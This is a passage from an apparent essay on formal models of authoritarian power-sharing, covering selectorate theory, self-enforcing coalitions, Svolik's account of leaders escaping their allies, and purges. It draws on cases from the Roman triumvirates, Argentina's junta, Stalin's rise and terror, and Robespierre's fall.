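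Researchers have proposed better measures of coalition size. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built one from the ratings of V-Dem, a research project that tracks political institutions around the world. They compared it with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy, so this too tested what governments provide, not whether supporters stay loyal. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, base their measure on ethnic groups. Their S is the population share of all groups that do not suffer political discrimination, and their W is the share of the groups represented in power. That may suit a study of which regions receive aid, but it would be misleading for a junta, because ten generals from the majority group would appear to have a coalition of millions.

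*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, by the political scientists Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, raises a deeper objection that better data would not resolve. It questions whether S and W are useful concepts at all in countries where formal rules for transferring power are absent or irrelevant. A party statute may give millions of members a theoretical path to the top committee, but a district official knows whether anyone from his district has ever taken it. If nobody has, the real pool of possible replacements is much smaller than the formal one, and the people at the top are harder to replace than S suggests.

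### Are supporters interchangeable?

The basic model gives every supporter the same weight, the same tastes and the same reward. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this a simplification and say they have developed companion models that relax it. But the argument relies heavily on it, because W/S is a supporter's chance of being chosen again only if a new leader could pick anyone in the selectorate. An officer whose soldiers are personally loyal to him, or a security chief who alone knows where the files are, has a much better chance than that, and so has less to fear from a coup.

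The model also assumes that supporters decide individually whether to desert, but a few people who meet every week can decide together. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues, against selectorate theory, that elites can check a dictator only when he shares power with a small number of them. Larger groups have conflicting interests and find it harder to coordinate. On this view, ten supporters are more dangerous to a leader than a hundred because the ten may all desert at once, even if he could quickly replace any one of them.

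*Coups* (2025), an extension of the model, also qualifies the idea that smaller is safer. It finds that coups are likely when a coalition is near the size that gives its members the least, which can be small or intermediate. As a tiny coalition grows, each member's share shrinks and he has less to lose. Past a certain size, members gain from further growth, because they are more likely to have a place under the next leader and the current one has to spend more to keep them. A ruler with a very small circle may therefore be safe, while one with a somewhat larger circle pays his supporters too little to keep them content.

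A policy brief from V-Dem presents research by Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who argue that both the number and the diversity of the groups backing a regime affect its survival. A coalition of ten officers from one academy class has the same W as a coalition of five officers, three party bosses and two oil ministers. In the second coalition, the five officers could overthrow the other five members by force, but the model doesn't capture that possibility because it gives every member equal weight.

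## Do juntas shrink to one ruler?

Five officers who have thrown five civilians out of a ruling coalition may then turn on one another. Gordon Tullock thought they usually would. In *Autocracy* (1987) he wrote that "the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man", and he pictured a series of plots. Each plot removes the plotters if it fails or their victims if it succeeds, so the council keeps shrinking unless the survivors bring in replacements.

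Dominic Ricottone's wiki page on *Autocracy* summarises the incentives that Tullock saw behind the plots. A ruling coalition divides the benefits of power among its members. A rival coalition can divide the same benefits among fewer people by purging the senior leaders and moving everyone else up a rank. Anyone who wants the top position also has to defect eventually, because autocrats rarely choose their successors.

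According to the same notes, Tullock's examples were the Soviet leadership after the deaths of Lenin and Stalin and after Khrushchev's overthrow, along with many South American juntas. He did not count how many councils never shrank to one ruler. The last Soviet example is also doubtful, since Brezhnev never became as free of his colleagues as Stalin had been. Zablotsky (1992), in *A Public Choice Approach to Military Coups d'Etat*, quotes Tullock's admission in *Autocracy* that he had no "general theory of dictatorship".

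The conjecture also raises the question of why a general would join a plot. If each plot makes the next one easier, a general who joins one may become the victim of a later one. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to take part.

### The rule for a stable coalition

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this puzzle in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) and returned to Tullock's conjecture in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009). They give each member of a ruling group a number for his power, which might come from troops, money or control of the police. Some members have more power than others, and any subgroup with more than half of the total can expel the rest.

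*An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) describes how the bargaining works. A member chosen at random proposes a smaller group, or the whole existing one, to rule. The people named vote in turn, and everyone left out counts as a no. If the members who vote yes have more than half of the total power, the proposal passes and the winners "kill" those outside the group, meaning they lose their power for good. The survivors then bargain again under the same rules. Once nobody wants to expel anyone else, they divide the spoils in proportion to their power.

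A member's share is his own power divided by the total power of the survivors, so he wants to be in the weakest group that includes him. But he must also avoid any group that will split again and leave him out. In selectorate theory, a defector worries that the new leader will replace him with an outsider, but this model has no outsiders, so he worries that his fellow plotters will remove him.

A self-enforcing coalition is one from which no subgroup able to expel the rest would gain by doing so, given what would follow. Write P(X) for the total power of a group X. Then X is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group Y such that

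P(Y) > ½ P(X), and Y is itself self-enforcing.

The definition refers to itself, but always to a smaller group, so it can be built up from a single person.

**One member.** A sole ruler has nobody left to expel him, so {any one person} is self-enforcing.

In the model, a junta of two shrinks to one ruler unless both members have exactly equal power, a case the model sets aside. If their powers are {4, 3}, the stronger man holds 4 of the 7 units, which is more than half. He is also self-enforcing on his own, so he expels his partner, leaving {4}.

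Suppose a group has three members, with strengths 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so a subgroup needs more than 6 to expel the others. No member has that much alone, but any two do. If the two weakest expelled the strongest, the member with strength 4 would then expel the one with strength 3. The weaker partner in any pair knows that he would be next, so he refuses, and all three stay. A group of three collapses only if one member is stronger than the other two combined.

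If a fourth man with 7.5 units joins, the group becomes {3, 4, 5, 7.5}, and a majority needs more than 9.75 of the 19.5 units. The three weaker men have 12 between them and already know that they can live together safely, so they expel the strongest.

The strongest man in the last example could also form a stable group, with 3 and 5 or with 4 and 5. The others turn him down because his power would entitle him to so much of the spoils. The member with 3 units gets 25 percent in {3, 4, 5} but about 19 percent in {3, 5, 7.5}, and the member with 5 gets about 42 percent in the first group and 32 percent in the second. The strongest man might offer them better terms, but the model doesn't allow such promises, and the others might not believe him anyway. When several self-enforcing groups are strong enough to win, the members therefore settle on the one with the least total power. In equilibrium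 they reach it in a single step, with no intermediate purges.

Tullock's conjecture holds for two rulers but not necessarily for three. A group of three can last even though its members are selfish and have no written rules, because they do not trust one another.

### When strength is a handicap

The expelled man in {3, 4, 5, 7.5} would have done better with a smaller army. Suppose he disbands part of it before the bargaining begins, reducing his power from 7.5 to 4.5. The stable majority with the least total power is now {3, 4, 4.5}, at 11.5. He keeps his seat and takes about 39 percent of the spoils instead of nothing. The man with 5 units loses his place and wishes he had disarmed too. This works only if giving up power is visible and hard to reverse, because the others would not be reassured if a general could recall his troops in a week.

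*Too Big to Prevail*, a working paper that combines theory with an experiment, finds a similar handicap for a different reason. In many real coalitions, members divide the prize only after joining forces, and a strong member can then demand to renegotiate. Others foresee this and prefer weaker partners. The experimental results support the prediction that being too strong can hurt a player.

Bringing in a new member can be just as dangerous. If {3, 4, 5} admits a man with only 2 units, the group's total rises to 14. The three weakest now have 9, a majority, and none of them is stronger than the other two combined, so they expel the man with 5. The strongest member of a stable group of three therefore has good reason to oppose promoting even a minor colleague.

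When all members have nearly equal power, a group's stability depends only on its size. Groups of 1, 3, 7 and 15 are stable, and each number in the series is twice the previous one plus one. In a group of four or five, any three members have a majority and would be stable on their own, so they expel the others. In a group of six, three members can have slightly more than half the power, which is enough to do the same. In a group of seven, a majority takes at least four people, and no group of four, five or six is stable, so everyone stays.

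A death can therefore do more damage than a plot. If one of seven near-equals dies, the remaining six are no longer stable, and three of them push out the other three. If one of three dies, one of the two survivors pushes out the other.

Requiring more than a simple majority does not reliably protect the members either. Suppose that expelling someone takes more than two thirds of the group's power. A pair such as {4, 5} becomes safe, because the stronger member has only 56 percent. But {3, 4, 5} was held together by the fear of being expelled next, and the new rule removes that fear. The members with 4 and 5 units have 75 percent between them, so they can expel the weakest member without either being able to expel the other afterwards.

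### Plotters who look one step ahead

The results change if members think only about the next division of spoils. Each then joins the weakest group that still has a majority, without considering whether it will last. In {3, 4, 5}, that group is {3, 4}. They expel 5, and then 4, the second strongest of the original three, expels 3 and rules alone.

| Power of each member | Far-sighted members end with | Short-sighted members end with |
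|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 4 alone | 4 alone |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 4 alone |
| 3, 4, 7.5 | 7.5 alone | 7.5 alone |
| 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | 3, 4 and 4.5 | 4.5 alone |
| 3, 4, 5, 7.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 7.5 alone |

Under these rules, a group of short-sighted members always shrinks to one ruler. When members have unequal power, all of them except the weakest together hold a majority, so there is always someone they can expel. This is an exact form of Tullock's conjecture, and it depends on plotters ignoring what happens next. In the bottom row, far-sighted members expel the strongest man first, while short-sighted members make him dictator because the weakest prefers sharing power with him for 29 percent of the spoils to sharing it with the other two for 25 percent.

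In an experiment, Jandoc and Juarez gave three people powers of 20, 35 and 45 and let them bargain under a version of the rules above. The predicted outcome is that all three stay together. If the players with 20 and 35 expel the player with 45, for example, the player with 35 can then take everything.

In almost every game, all three players stayed together at most half the time. Players with 35 or 45 units tended to propose a pair, usually with the weakest player, who had 20. About half of the weakest players accepted such offers, but nearly all of them agreed when someone proposed keeping all three. Groups of three became more common as players gained experience, and slightly more common when the prize rose from $5 to $20 or $50.

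The weak players who accepted may have chosen sensibly. A player with 20 units gets 20 percent of the prize if all three players stay, and 36 percent if he shares it only with the player who has 35. If refusing would lead to the group of three, he can expect to earn more by joining the pair if he thinks his partner is more than 55 percent likely to leave him alone. If his partner has 45 units, the threshold is 65 percent. Some stronger players did leave their partners alone, although it cost them money. Jandoc and Juarez suggest that these players may have cared about fairness, or hoped for the same treatment when they drew a low number in a later game.

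The experiment gives some support to both sides. Many people are short-sighted enough at first for Tullock to be right, but they learn to behave more as the model predicts. They learned by playing repeatedly, however, and a general who misjudges his partner is unlikely to get another chance, so he can learn only from what has happened to others. But he also has much more to lose than $50 and far longer to think, and anyone who has reached the top of an army has probably seen several colleagues make the same mistake.

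### Two Roman triumvirates

Rome had two well-known alliances of three men. Julius Caesar, Pompey and Marcus Crassus formed the first, an informal one, around 60 BC to get their way against the Senate, and renewed it in 56 BC. Parthian troops killed Crassus at Carrhae in 53 BC. Caesar marched on Italy in January 49 BC, defeated Pompey the following year and became dictator.

This fits the model well in outline. The alliance survived for about seven years with three members, an outside event removed one of them, and the remaining two fought until one ruled. But in the model, the stronger partner attacks at once, while these two men waited about four years. Their bond had also weakened in 54 BC, when Julia, Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife, died. The three also never ruled Rome alone. The Senate still had independent power, and Pompey eventually sided with it.

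The second triumvirate was an official body, created by a law in 43 BC that gave Octavian, Mark Antony and Marcus Lepidus joint power to reorganise the state. They had their enemies killed, and Octavian and Antony defeated Caesar's assassins at Philippi in 42 BC. In 36 BC Octavian removed Lepidus. The two remaining triumvirs went to war within five years, and Octavian won at Actium in 31 BC.

Once again, the two remaining members fought after the third had gone. But the model does not explain why the group shrank from three members to two and stayed there for years. If none of the three men was stronger than the other two combined, the group was stable, and the weaker of Octavian and Antony should have protected Lepidus to avoid being removed next. If Octavian was already stronger than the other two combined, he should have removed Antony as well.

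Lepidus's fall in 36 BC suggests where the model goes wrong. He had brought a large army to Sicily to help fight Sextus Pompey, a son of Caesar's old rival, and after the victory he claimed the island for himself. Octavian went to his camp and won over his soldiers, which left Lepidus without an army. Octavian let him live and remain Rome's chief priest. No majority voted Lepidus out, and Antony was in the east, at war with Parthia. The model treats Lepidus's power as a fixed number, but it depended on soldiers who could change their minds.

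### Argentina's three services

The junta that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 comes closer to the stable group of three. Jorge Videla, Emilio Massera and Orlando Agosti, the commanders of the army, navy and air force, seized power together in March 1976. The junta gave itself authority to appoint and dismiss the president, and the three services divided ministries and other posts roughly in thirds.

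All three original commanders had left the junta by early 1979, and their successors took their seats. The junta replaced Videla with Viola as president in March 1981, and overthrew Viola that December in favour of Leopoldo Galtieri, the army commander. Galtieri kept his command and his seat on the junta, so he had more formal authority than Viola, but he did not become a personal ruler. In April 1982 he ordered the invasion of the Falkland Islands. British forces retook them in June, and his fellow generals forced him out within days. The navy and air force then withdrew from the junta, and the army alone installed the last military president, Reynaldo Bignone. The two services returned later that year, and the officers handed power to an elected government in December 1983.

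The junta changed presidents several times but did not shrink until it lost a war. It governed for seven years and nine months, close to the eight-year median for military and personalist regimes in Geddes and colleagues' data.

Whether this confirms the model depends on what counts as power. The army had more soldiers than the navy and air force together, so by that measure it had a majority, and the model wrongly predicts that it would rule alone. If the three services had roughly equal political weight, perhaps because the army was too divided to act as a single member, the model correctly predicts a stable group. Historians who already know the outcome can usually choose numbers that fit it. A real test would require estimating each member's power beforehand.

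Tullock wrote about individual men, but the lasting partners in Argentina were organisations such as the navy. Massera, an ambitious admiral, had to give up his command when his term ended. Removing a commander did not reduce the number of partners, because another officer from his service took his place. The series of plots Tullock describes can reduce a council to one man only if each member's seat disappears when he is removed.

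### What holds the result up

A group of three is stable only while its members' power stays fixed. In {3, 4, 5}, the member with 5 units of power becomes sole ruler if he grows past 7 while the other two stay the same, and a new source of power, such as AI, could make that happen. The other two may foresee this and expel him while they still can, but the member with 4 units will then expel the member with 3. The weakest member loses whether he acts or waits, so an expected shift in power can break up the group before it happens.

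Winners may also use their winnings to become stronger. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) analysed groups in which each member's power grows with his share of the prize. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, a dissertation on the same problem, finds that self-enforcement can then fail, and that restoring it requires limits on how power is distributed or on which coalitions can form. In *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, Luo (2023) models a ruler who can grab more power over time, up to some limit, while the opposition gets chances to fight him first. Power in that model is the probability of winning a fight, so the stronger side can lose.

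Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model rules out such an upset, because it assumes that the side with more power always wins and loses nothing by fighting. Sudan shows how much these assumptions matter. Burhan and Dagalo each had an army, and the model correctly implies that they could not remain partners. But it also implies that the stronger would quickly control the country, and two and a half years into the war neither did. If members expect a fight to ruin the winner too, a pair may last much longer than the model implies, though it may also end far more violently.

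Everyone in the model also knows exactly how strong everyone else is. In a real junta, a man with 4 units of strength may believe he has 6. An officer may not know whether his own regiment will follow him, as Lepidus discovered. Adding up the members' strengths is another simplification, since two commanders who despise each other may be weaker together than the sum of their forces.

Members also see each proposal and can vote on it before anyone loses his place. This favours stability because it rules out surprise attacks. The weak partner in {3, 4, 5} is safe because he can refuse an offer, but refusing would not protect him from a colleague who arrested him without warning.

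Finally, the members have to look far ahead and trust one another to do so. In a group of three, it is the two weaker men who have to do this. The strongest is safe only as long as member 3 refuses member 4's offer, so one gullible colleague can bring him down. The reasoning becomes much harder as the group grows. Seven people can form 127 coalitions, counting single members and the whole group, and each member needs to know which would last. A junta of seven near-equals is stable in theory, but its members may find it much harder than the members of a triumvirate to recognise that they are safe.

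## How does a leader escape the control of his allies?

A chairman who signs the appointments can change the balance of power inside a ruling group without a vote. For example, he can give a friend command of the capital's garrison, and a year later put another friend in charge of the police files. Svolik built his 2009 model around such moves. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin leave them out, because in their model every member has a fixed amount of power.

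In Svolik's model, the leader shares power with a ruling coalition and can use his position to take power from it. The allies cannot see clearly what he is doing, and they can punish him only by staging a coup, which may fail. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, attribute the leader's escape to poor information combined with a commitment problem. Allies who saw everything he did could stop him early, and there would be no power grab to hide if he could bind himself to the original bargain.

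### One appointment at a time

Here is an invented example, simpler than Svolik's model. An ally's place is worth 100 to him under the original bargain. The leader's first power grab lowers that to 72, partly because the ally now has reason to expect more, and each later grab lowers it by another 5. Each grab also lowers a coup's chance of success by ten percentage points. A successful coup restores the original bargain, and a failed one leaves the ally with nothing.

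| Power grab | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of accepting the grab | Expected value of a coup | What allies do if they notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 72 | 80 | Revolt |
| Second | 70% | 67 | 70 | Revolt |
| Third | 60% | 62 | 60 | Accept |
| Fourth | 50% | 57 | 50 | Accept |

Suppose that allies notice half of all power grabs, and that a leader who survives a coup is as strong as one whose grab went unnoticed. Of 100 leaders who try this, 40 are overthrown after the first grab and 21 after the second. The other 39 are then safe from their allies, who are worse off than before but would, on average, lose even more by revolting.

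Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the leader's allies can credibly threaten to remove him, and established once they cannot. In the example, the risk of removal is 40 percent at the first power grab, 35 percent at the second and zero after that. Some leaders will find the early risk too great and remain first among equals for years. The model can therefore explain both very short and very long tenures without assuming that the long-lasting dictators were cleverer.

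Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that fixed labels such as "personalist regime" hide this gradual process, which also occurs in governments that would not be called personalist. But a leader can also gain power suddenly. The political scientist John J. Chin and his co-authors find that dictators make large, rapid gains in personal power after failed coups, which reveal threats and give them a motive and an opportunity to act. Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 as chairman of a council of twelve officers. After a council member led a failed plot against him in 1975, only five members remained, and the council ceased to exist in 1977.

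### How many allies have to desert

Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, work out what makes the allies' threat credible. Let κ be the share of all the power in a country that a government needs, and λ the share that the leader holds himself. He recruits allies to supply the rest, κ − λ. A challenger can draw on the notables outside the government, who hold 1 − κ, but he also needs κ in total, so allies holding 2κ − 1 must join him. As a fraction of the leader's allies, that is

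ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

If a government needs 60 percent of the power and the leader holds 20 percent, half of his allies must desert before he falls. If his own share grows to 35 percent, he needs fewer allies, and four fifths of them must desert before he falls.

Each ally has his own slightly inaccurate estimate of what the challenger would give him. Let *b* be what the leader pays him for staying loyal, *r* the punishment for joining a revolt that fails, and *ρ* the share of allies who must desert for a revolt to succeed. Boix and Svolik show that the model has only one equilibrium, in which an ally rebels if his estimate is above *ρ*(*b* + *r*). With *b* = 2 and *r* = 4, the challenger's offer must look better than 3 when half of the allies have to desert, and better than 4.8 when four fifths have to. Raising the share from half to four fifths therefore raises the threshold by 60 percent,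 without the leader paying anyone more. Because the threshold depends on the sum of *b* and *r*, he can also pay his allies less if he punishes failed rebels more harshly.

Boix and Svolik's account differs from Singh's account of coups, in which a plotter can win with a small minority by changing what officers expect of one another. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations alone decide revolts when the stakes are so high. In their equilibrium, the allies' expectations follow from the balance of power and the rewards on offer. If Singh is right, a plotter who bluffs well could overthrow even an established leader.

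### What regular meetings reveal

An ally who does not receive his share may not know whether the leader stole it or the treasury is empty. In Boix and Svolik's model, there is something to share in good years and nothing in a crisis, and only the leader sees the accounts. To deter theft, the allies have to threaten a revolt whenever they go unpaid, so they sometimes turn on an honest leader. If a crisis comes one year in five and half of these revolts succeed, an honest leader has a 10 percent chance of losing office each year.

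A council that reviews spending, or a party committee that meets on fixed dates, can remove this suspicion. An honest leader can then expect to last longer, which gives him more to lose by cheating. Suppose the allies receive 40 percent of the benefits in good years and the other numbers stay the same. The leader keeps his promises if his discount factor is at least 0.67 without such institutions, or 0.63 with them. If the chance that a revolt succeeds drops to 10 percent, the thresholds rise to 0.91 and 0.89. In this example, institutions matter only for leaders whose discount factors fall in a narrow range, and they cannot preserve the bargain once the allies can no longer revolt.

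Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*. A leader who hands out ministries and oil contracts has shared power only if the recipients could punish him for taking them back. The supporters in selectorate theory can't do that, because nothing stops the leader from replacing them next year. Where institutions are weak, allies need weapons or troops to enforce a bargain, which they can also use to overthrow him. So even a leader who means to treat his allies fairly has a reason to want them weaker.

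Mexico is one of Boix and Svolik's two historical cases. More than 50 presidents held office in the country's first four decades of independence, about one every nine months. After President-elect Álvaro Obregón was assassinated in 1928, Plutarco Calles brought the country's regional strongmen and political machines into a single party. About a quarter of the army rebelled in 1929 and lost. Within a few years the presidency was changing hands peacefully on a six-year schedule. Presidents had great influence over the choice of successor but could not build a permanent following of their own. Boix and Svolik also point out that by 1928 no remaining strongman could easily seize power. Because this balance of power existed before the party, the case doesn't show how much the party achieved by itself.

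Boix and Svolik's statistical evidence concerns legislatures, which are easier to count than committee meetings. Between 1945 and 2001, coups accounted for 58 percent of leaders' exits in dictatorships without a legislature and 20 percent in those with one. Leaders lasted an average of 6.1 years without a legislature and 8.5 with one. After controlling for income, growth, type of regime and other factors, they estimate that a legislature cuts the risk of a coup to about an eighth.

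An effect that large probably includes some reverse causation. Boix and Svolik's own figures show that leaders who take power by coup tend to close legislatures, so countries without a legislature are often those where officers have recently shown that they can overthrow a government. A leader who already feels safe may also be readier to tolerate a legislature. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* similarly finds that dictators who create parties tend to face fewer coups, but it treats the party as the dictator's protection against fellow officers rather than their means of watching him. Either role would lead to fewer coups, but the allies would be stronger if the party helped them watch the dictator and weaker if it protected him from them.

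The same estimates cast doubt on the idea that leaders become safer as they escape their allies. With Boix and Svolik's controls included, the risk of a coup no longer falls with time in office. It shows no statistically significant trend across 522 leaders and 152 coups, and rises slightly in a smaller sample with more controls. The decline in the raw data may therefore reflect differences between kinds of dictatorship more than the growing strength of individual leaders. But if leaders create legislatures as they become secure, controlling for legislatures would hide part of the effect. Boix and Svolik's statistical model also cannot detect a risk that rises at first and falls later.

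### Waiting for a colleague to act

In Boix and Svolik's formula, a leader with many allies is vulnerable because he needs them all and a smaller fraction of them can bring him down. But a larger coalition may restrain him less if each member waits for another to take the risk.

Game theorists call this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that one member who denounces the leader is enough to stop him. Everyone gains 80 if that happens, but the person who speaks loses 20 through the leader's revenge. If all members behave alike, each stays silent just often enough to make the others indifferent between speaking and waiting. With *n* members, the chance that nobody speaks is

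(20/80)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

Adding members who could stop the leader makes it less likely that anyone will. The chance that everyone stays silent is about 6 percent in a group of two, 13 percent in a group of three and 21 percent in a group of ten. In the group of ten, each member stays silent 86 percent of the time.

The two results conflict because they assume different rewards. In Boix and Svolik's model, the challenger rewards only those who join him, so nobody gains by staying at home while others fight. In the volunteer's dilemma, members who stay silent benefit as much as the one who speaks. The first assumption fits a coup whose organiser hands out ministries afterwards. The second fits an early warning about the leader's appointments, which protects everybody but makes a powerful enemy for the person who gives it. Free-riding is therefore likely to do the most harm early on, when the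 leader would still be easy to stop.

The allies' cohesion matters as well as their number, as *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* stresses. Ten men who trust one another may be better able to share the risk of speaking out than three who each hope to use the leader against the other two.

### Stalin from 1922 to 1929

Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922. The post gave him influence over who became a provincial party secretary, and any single appointment looked routine. These secretaries shaped the delegations to party congresses, the congresses elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee elected the Politburo.

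Lenin, who was seriously ill, warned in notes he dictated in December 1922 and January 1923 that Stalin had gathered enormous power, and proposed removing him as general secretary. Senior party members heard the notes in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. Leon Trotsky, the commissar for war, had the most to gain from Stalin's removal but said nothing. Grigory Zinoviev, who ran the party in Leningrad, and Lev Kamenev, who ran it in Moscow, defended Stalin because they wanted his help against Trotsky.

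Stalin and his allies Zinoviev and Kamenev forced Trotsky out of the war commissariat in January 1925. His allies wanted to punish Trotsky further, but Stalin objected. He later told a party congress that cutting off one leader today would mean cutting off another tomorrow.

Zinoviev and Kamenev then turned against Stalin. At the congress of December 1925, Kamenev openly opposed one-man leadership, and the delegates backed Stalin's side by 559 votes to 65. By then Stalin had a new ally in Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, who favoured concessions to the peasants. Within weeks of the congress, Stalin's supporters took over Zinoviev's organisation in Leningrad. Zinoviev and Kamenev made peace with Trotsky in 1926, but all three had lost their Politburo seats by the end of that year, and the party had expelled them by the end of 1927.

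Early in 1928 Stalin began seizing grain from the peasants, and Bukharin opposed it. That July Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev, whom he had helped to defeat, and told him that Stalin would destroy them all. Bukharin could not find a majority in the Politburo, and he lost his seat in November 1929.

The Politburo had seven full members in mid-1924, and by the end of 1930 Stalin was the only one of them left. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, seven is one of the stable sizes for a ruling group if members are nearly equal in power and their power stays fixed. But Stalin's power grew with every round of appointments. In 1924 his colleagues could probably have removed him but chose not to. In 1925 two of them tried and lost heavily, and in 1928 Bukharin could not assemble a majority.

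Poor information explains only part of this. Stalin's colleagues had heard Lenin's written warning about him, but they misjudged which colleague was the most dangerous, and at each stage some of them needed Stalin's help against somebody else.

Historians can disagree about when Stalin became an established dictator in Svolik's sense. He had no serious rival after 1929, but Boix and Svolik think he could rule alone only after the terror of the later 1930s. *And Then There Was One!* (2012), the chapter on personal dictatorship in Svolik's book, quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk's judgement that the Soviet Union was an oligarchy in every period except Stalin's dictatorship. The Politburo's formal rules hardly changed under him. He decided which members to invite, when they met and what they discussed, and they often met late at night and without minutes. As his health declined and he spent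 more time away from Moscow, his colleagues began to meet regularly without him, 39 times in 1950 and 42 times in 1952, with a settled membership and agendas. Boix and Svolik take this as evidence that Stalin's power, rather than a defect in the rules, had stopped the Politburo from working.

The Politburo's feuds in the 1920s destroyed the collective leadership, but they did not end the regime or loosen the party's hold on the country. Stalin ruled until his death in 1953, and the party governed until 1991.

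## Do purges weaken the group that carries them out?

Stalin first removed his rivals of the 1920s from their posts, and by the end of 1938 he had killed most of them, along with most of the party's Central Committee. A purge can deprive a country of its best generals and still make the ruler safer, because those generals were also the people best able to overthrow him. Its effects on the state, the ruling group and the leader should therefore be judged separately. A weakened army supports the infighting argument only if somebody else can use the weakness to take power.

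### Paris, March to July 1794

In early 1794 France was at war with most of its neighbours, and the twelve deputies of the Committee of Public Safety ran the government. The elected assembly, the National Convention, had to renew the committee's powers every month. Maximilien Robespierre was the best-known member but had no formal authority over the others.

The committee moved first against the radicals around the journalist Jacques Hébert, who had called for an uprising. The police arrested them in mid-March and they went to the guillotine on 24 March. Georges Danton and his friends, who wanted to relax the Terror, followed on 5 April. Marie-Jean Hérault de Séchelles, who died with Danton, had sat on the committee. The Convention could have protected Danton, one of its most famous members, but it voted to prosecute him.

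On 10 June a new law denied defendants lawyers and made death the only penalty. Many deputies feared that it also let the committee put them on trial without the Convention's consent. The Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris sentenced about 1,400 people to death in the next seven weeks. The French victory at Fleurus on 26 June weakened the case for emergency rule. Robespierre, who had quarrelled with his colleagues, stayed away from the committee for most of July.

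On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that a conspiracy included members of the governing committees, but he refused to name the conspirators. The next day, deputies who expected to be named shouted him down, and the Convention ordered his arrest. Two members of his committee, Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne and Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois, helped overthrow him. The city government freed him, but most of the National Guardsmen who had gathered to defend him went home during the night. The Convention's forces seized him early on 28 July, and he was guillotined that day with 21 others.

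The survivors on the committee soon lost their power. The Convention cut back the committee's authority and began rotating its members, and in April 1795 it voted to deport Billaud-Varenne and Collot d'Herbois. The purges destroyed both the leader and the group, but the republic survived, and its armies overran the Netherlands in the winter of 1794–95.

### Moscow, 1934 to 1938

In December 1934 an assassin killed Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad, and Stalin used the murder to justify a widening hunt for traitors. The state executed Zinoviev and Kamenev in August 1936 and Bukharin in March 1938. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session of the party congress that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates of the Central Committee elected in 1934, or 70 percent. Khrushchev had a motive to blame Stalin alone, since he had directed purges in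 Moscow and Ukraine, but his listeners had known many of the dead.

The army also lost most of its senior commanders. In June 1937 a military court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior officers, and executioners shot them within hours. Three of the five marshals were dead by early 1939. Historians often cite losses of 13 of 15 army commanders and 50 of 57 corps commanders. Lower down, the army discharged about 35,000 officers in 1937 and 1938 and had reinstated roughly a third by 1940.

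The Red Army then performed badly. About 127,000 of its soldiers died in a war against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, around five times the Finnish toll, and German forces captured some three million Soviet soldiers in 1941. Khrushchev blamed the purge. The historian Roger Reese gives more weight to the army's growth, since it more than tripled in size between 1938 and 1941 and would have run short of trained officers even without the purge.

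Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov used Red Army personnel records to study how repression affected ordinary soldiers. Men from places that had suffered more repression before the war were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they won fewer decorations for bravery. This suggests that terror made soldiers more obedient but less willing to take the initiative. But the study measures repression in soldiers' home districts, so it can't show how much the loss of Tukhachevsky and his colleagues weakened the army.

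So the purge probably weakened the state, although nobody can say by how much, but it did not weaken Stalin. Anastas Mikoyan, a Politburo member, recalled in his memoirs that a week after the German invasion, when Stalin had stopped coming to work, a group of leaders went to his country house. Mikoyan thought Stalin expected them to arrest him, but they had come to ask him to head a new war cabinet.

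Whether a purge weakens the group depends on how one defines the group. After Stalin's purges, most of the people who had led the party in 1934 were dead. But the party kept its monopoly of power, and younger officials who owed their promotions to Stalin filled the vacancies. By Geddes and colleagues' definition, the same regime was still in power.

### Why Robespierre fell and Stalin survived

Robespierre threatened people who could still meet, vote and give orders to armed men. Several of his enemies sat on the Committee of General Security, a separate body that supervised the political police. Stalin controlled the secret police. He replaced its chief in 1936 and again in 1938, and both of the men he dismissed were later shot.

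*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) argues that a leader can carry out a large, violent purge only if he completely controls the secret police and similar forces. He has usually gained that control through many smaller purges. If so, Stalin may have been able to order the terror because he was already safe, and the fact that he outlived it by fifteen years doesn't show that it made him safe.

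The two men also gave their colleagues different reasons to fight back. Suppose, as a simplification, that a rebel dies if the revolt fails and lives if it succeeds. Someone who stays quiet dies only if he is on the list. He should then rebel when

chance that the revolt succeeds > 1 − chance that he is on the list.

When Danton fell, a deputy who put his own risk at 5 percent would have joined a revolt only if it was at least 95 percent likely to succeed. After Robespierre's speech of 26 July, a 50 percent chance of success was enough for a deputy who thought he had an even chance of being on the list. Robespierre named nobody, which lowered the threshold for all the deputies at once, while they were in the same building.

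The members of Stalin's Central Committee did not revolt, even though they had a 70 percent chance of being shot. By the same arithmetic, a revolt with slightly more than a 30 percent chance of success would have been safer than waiting. But they did not know in advance how likely they were to be shot. The arrests came over many months, and each member could hope that the case against his neighbour was genuine or would be the last. Anyone who suggested a revolt also risked being denounced. Even a member who guessed the danger correctly may have thought a revolt had much less than a 30 percent chance of success.

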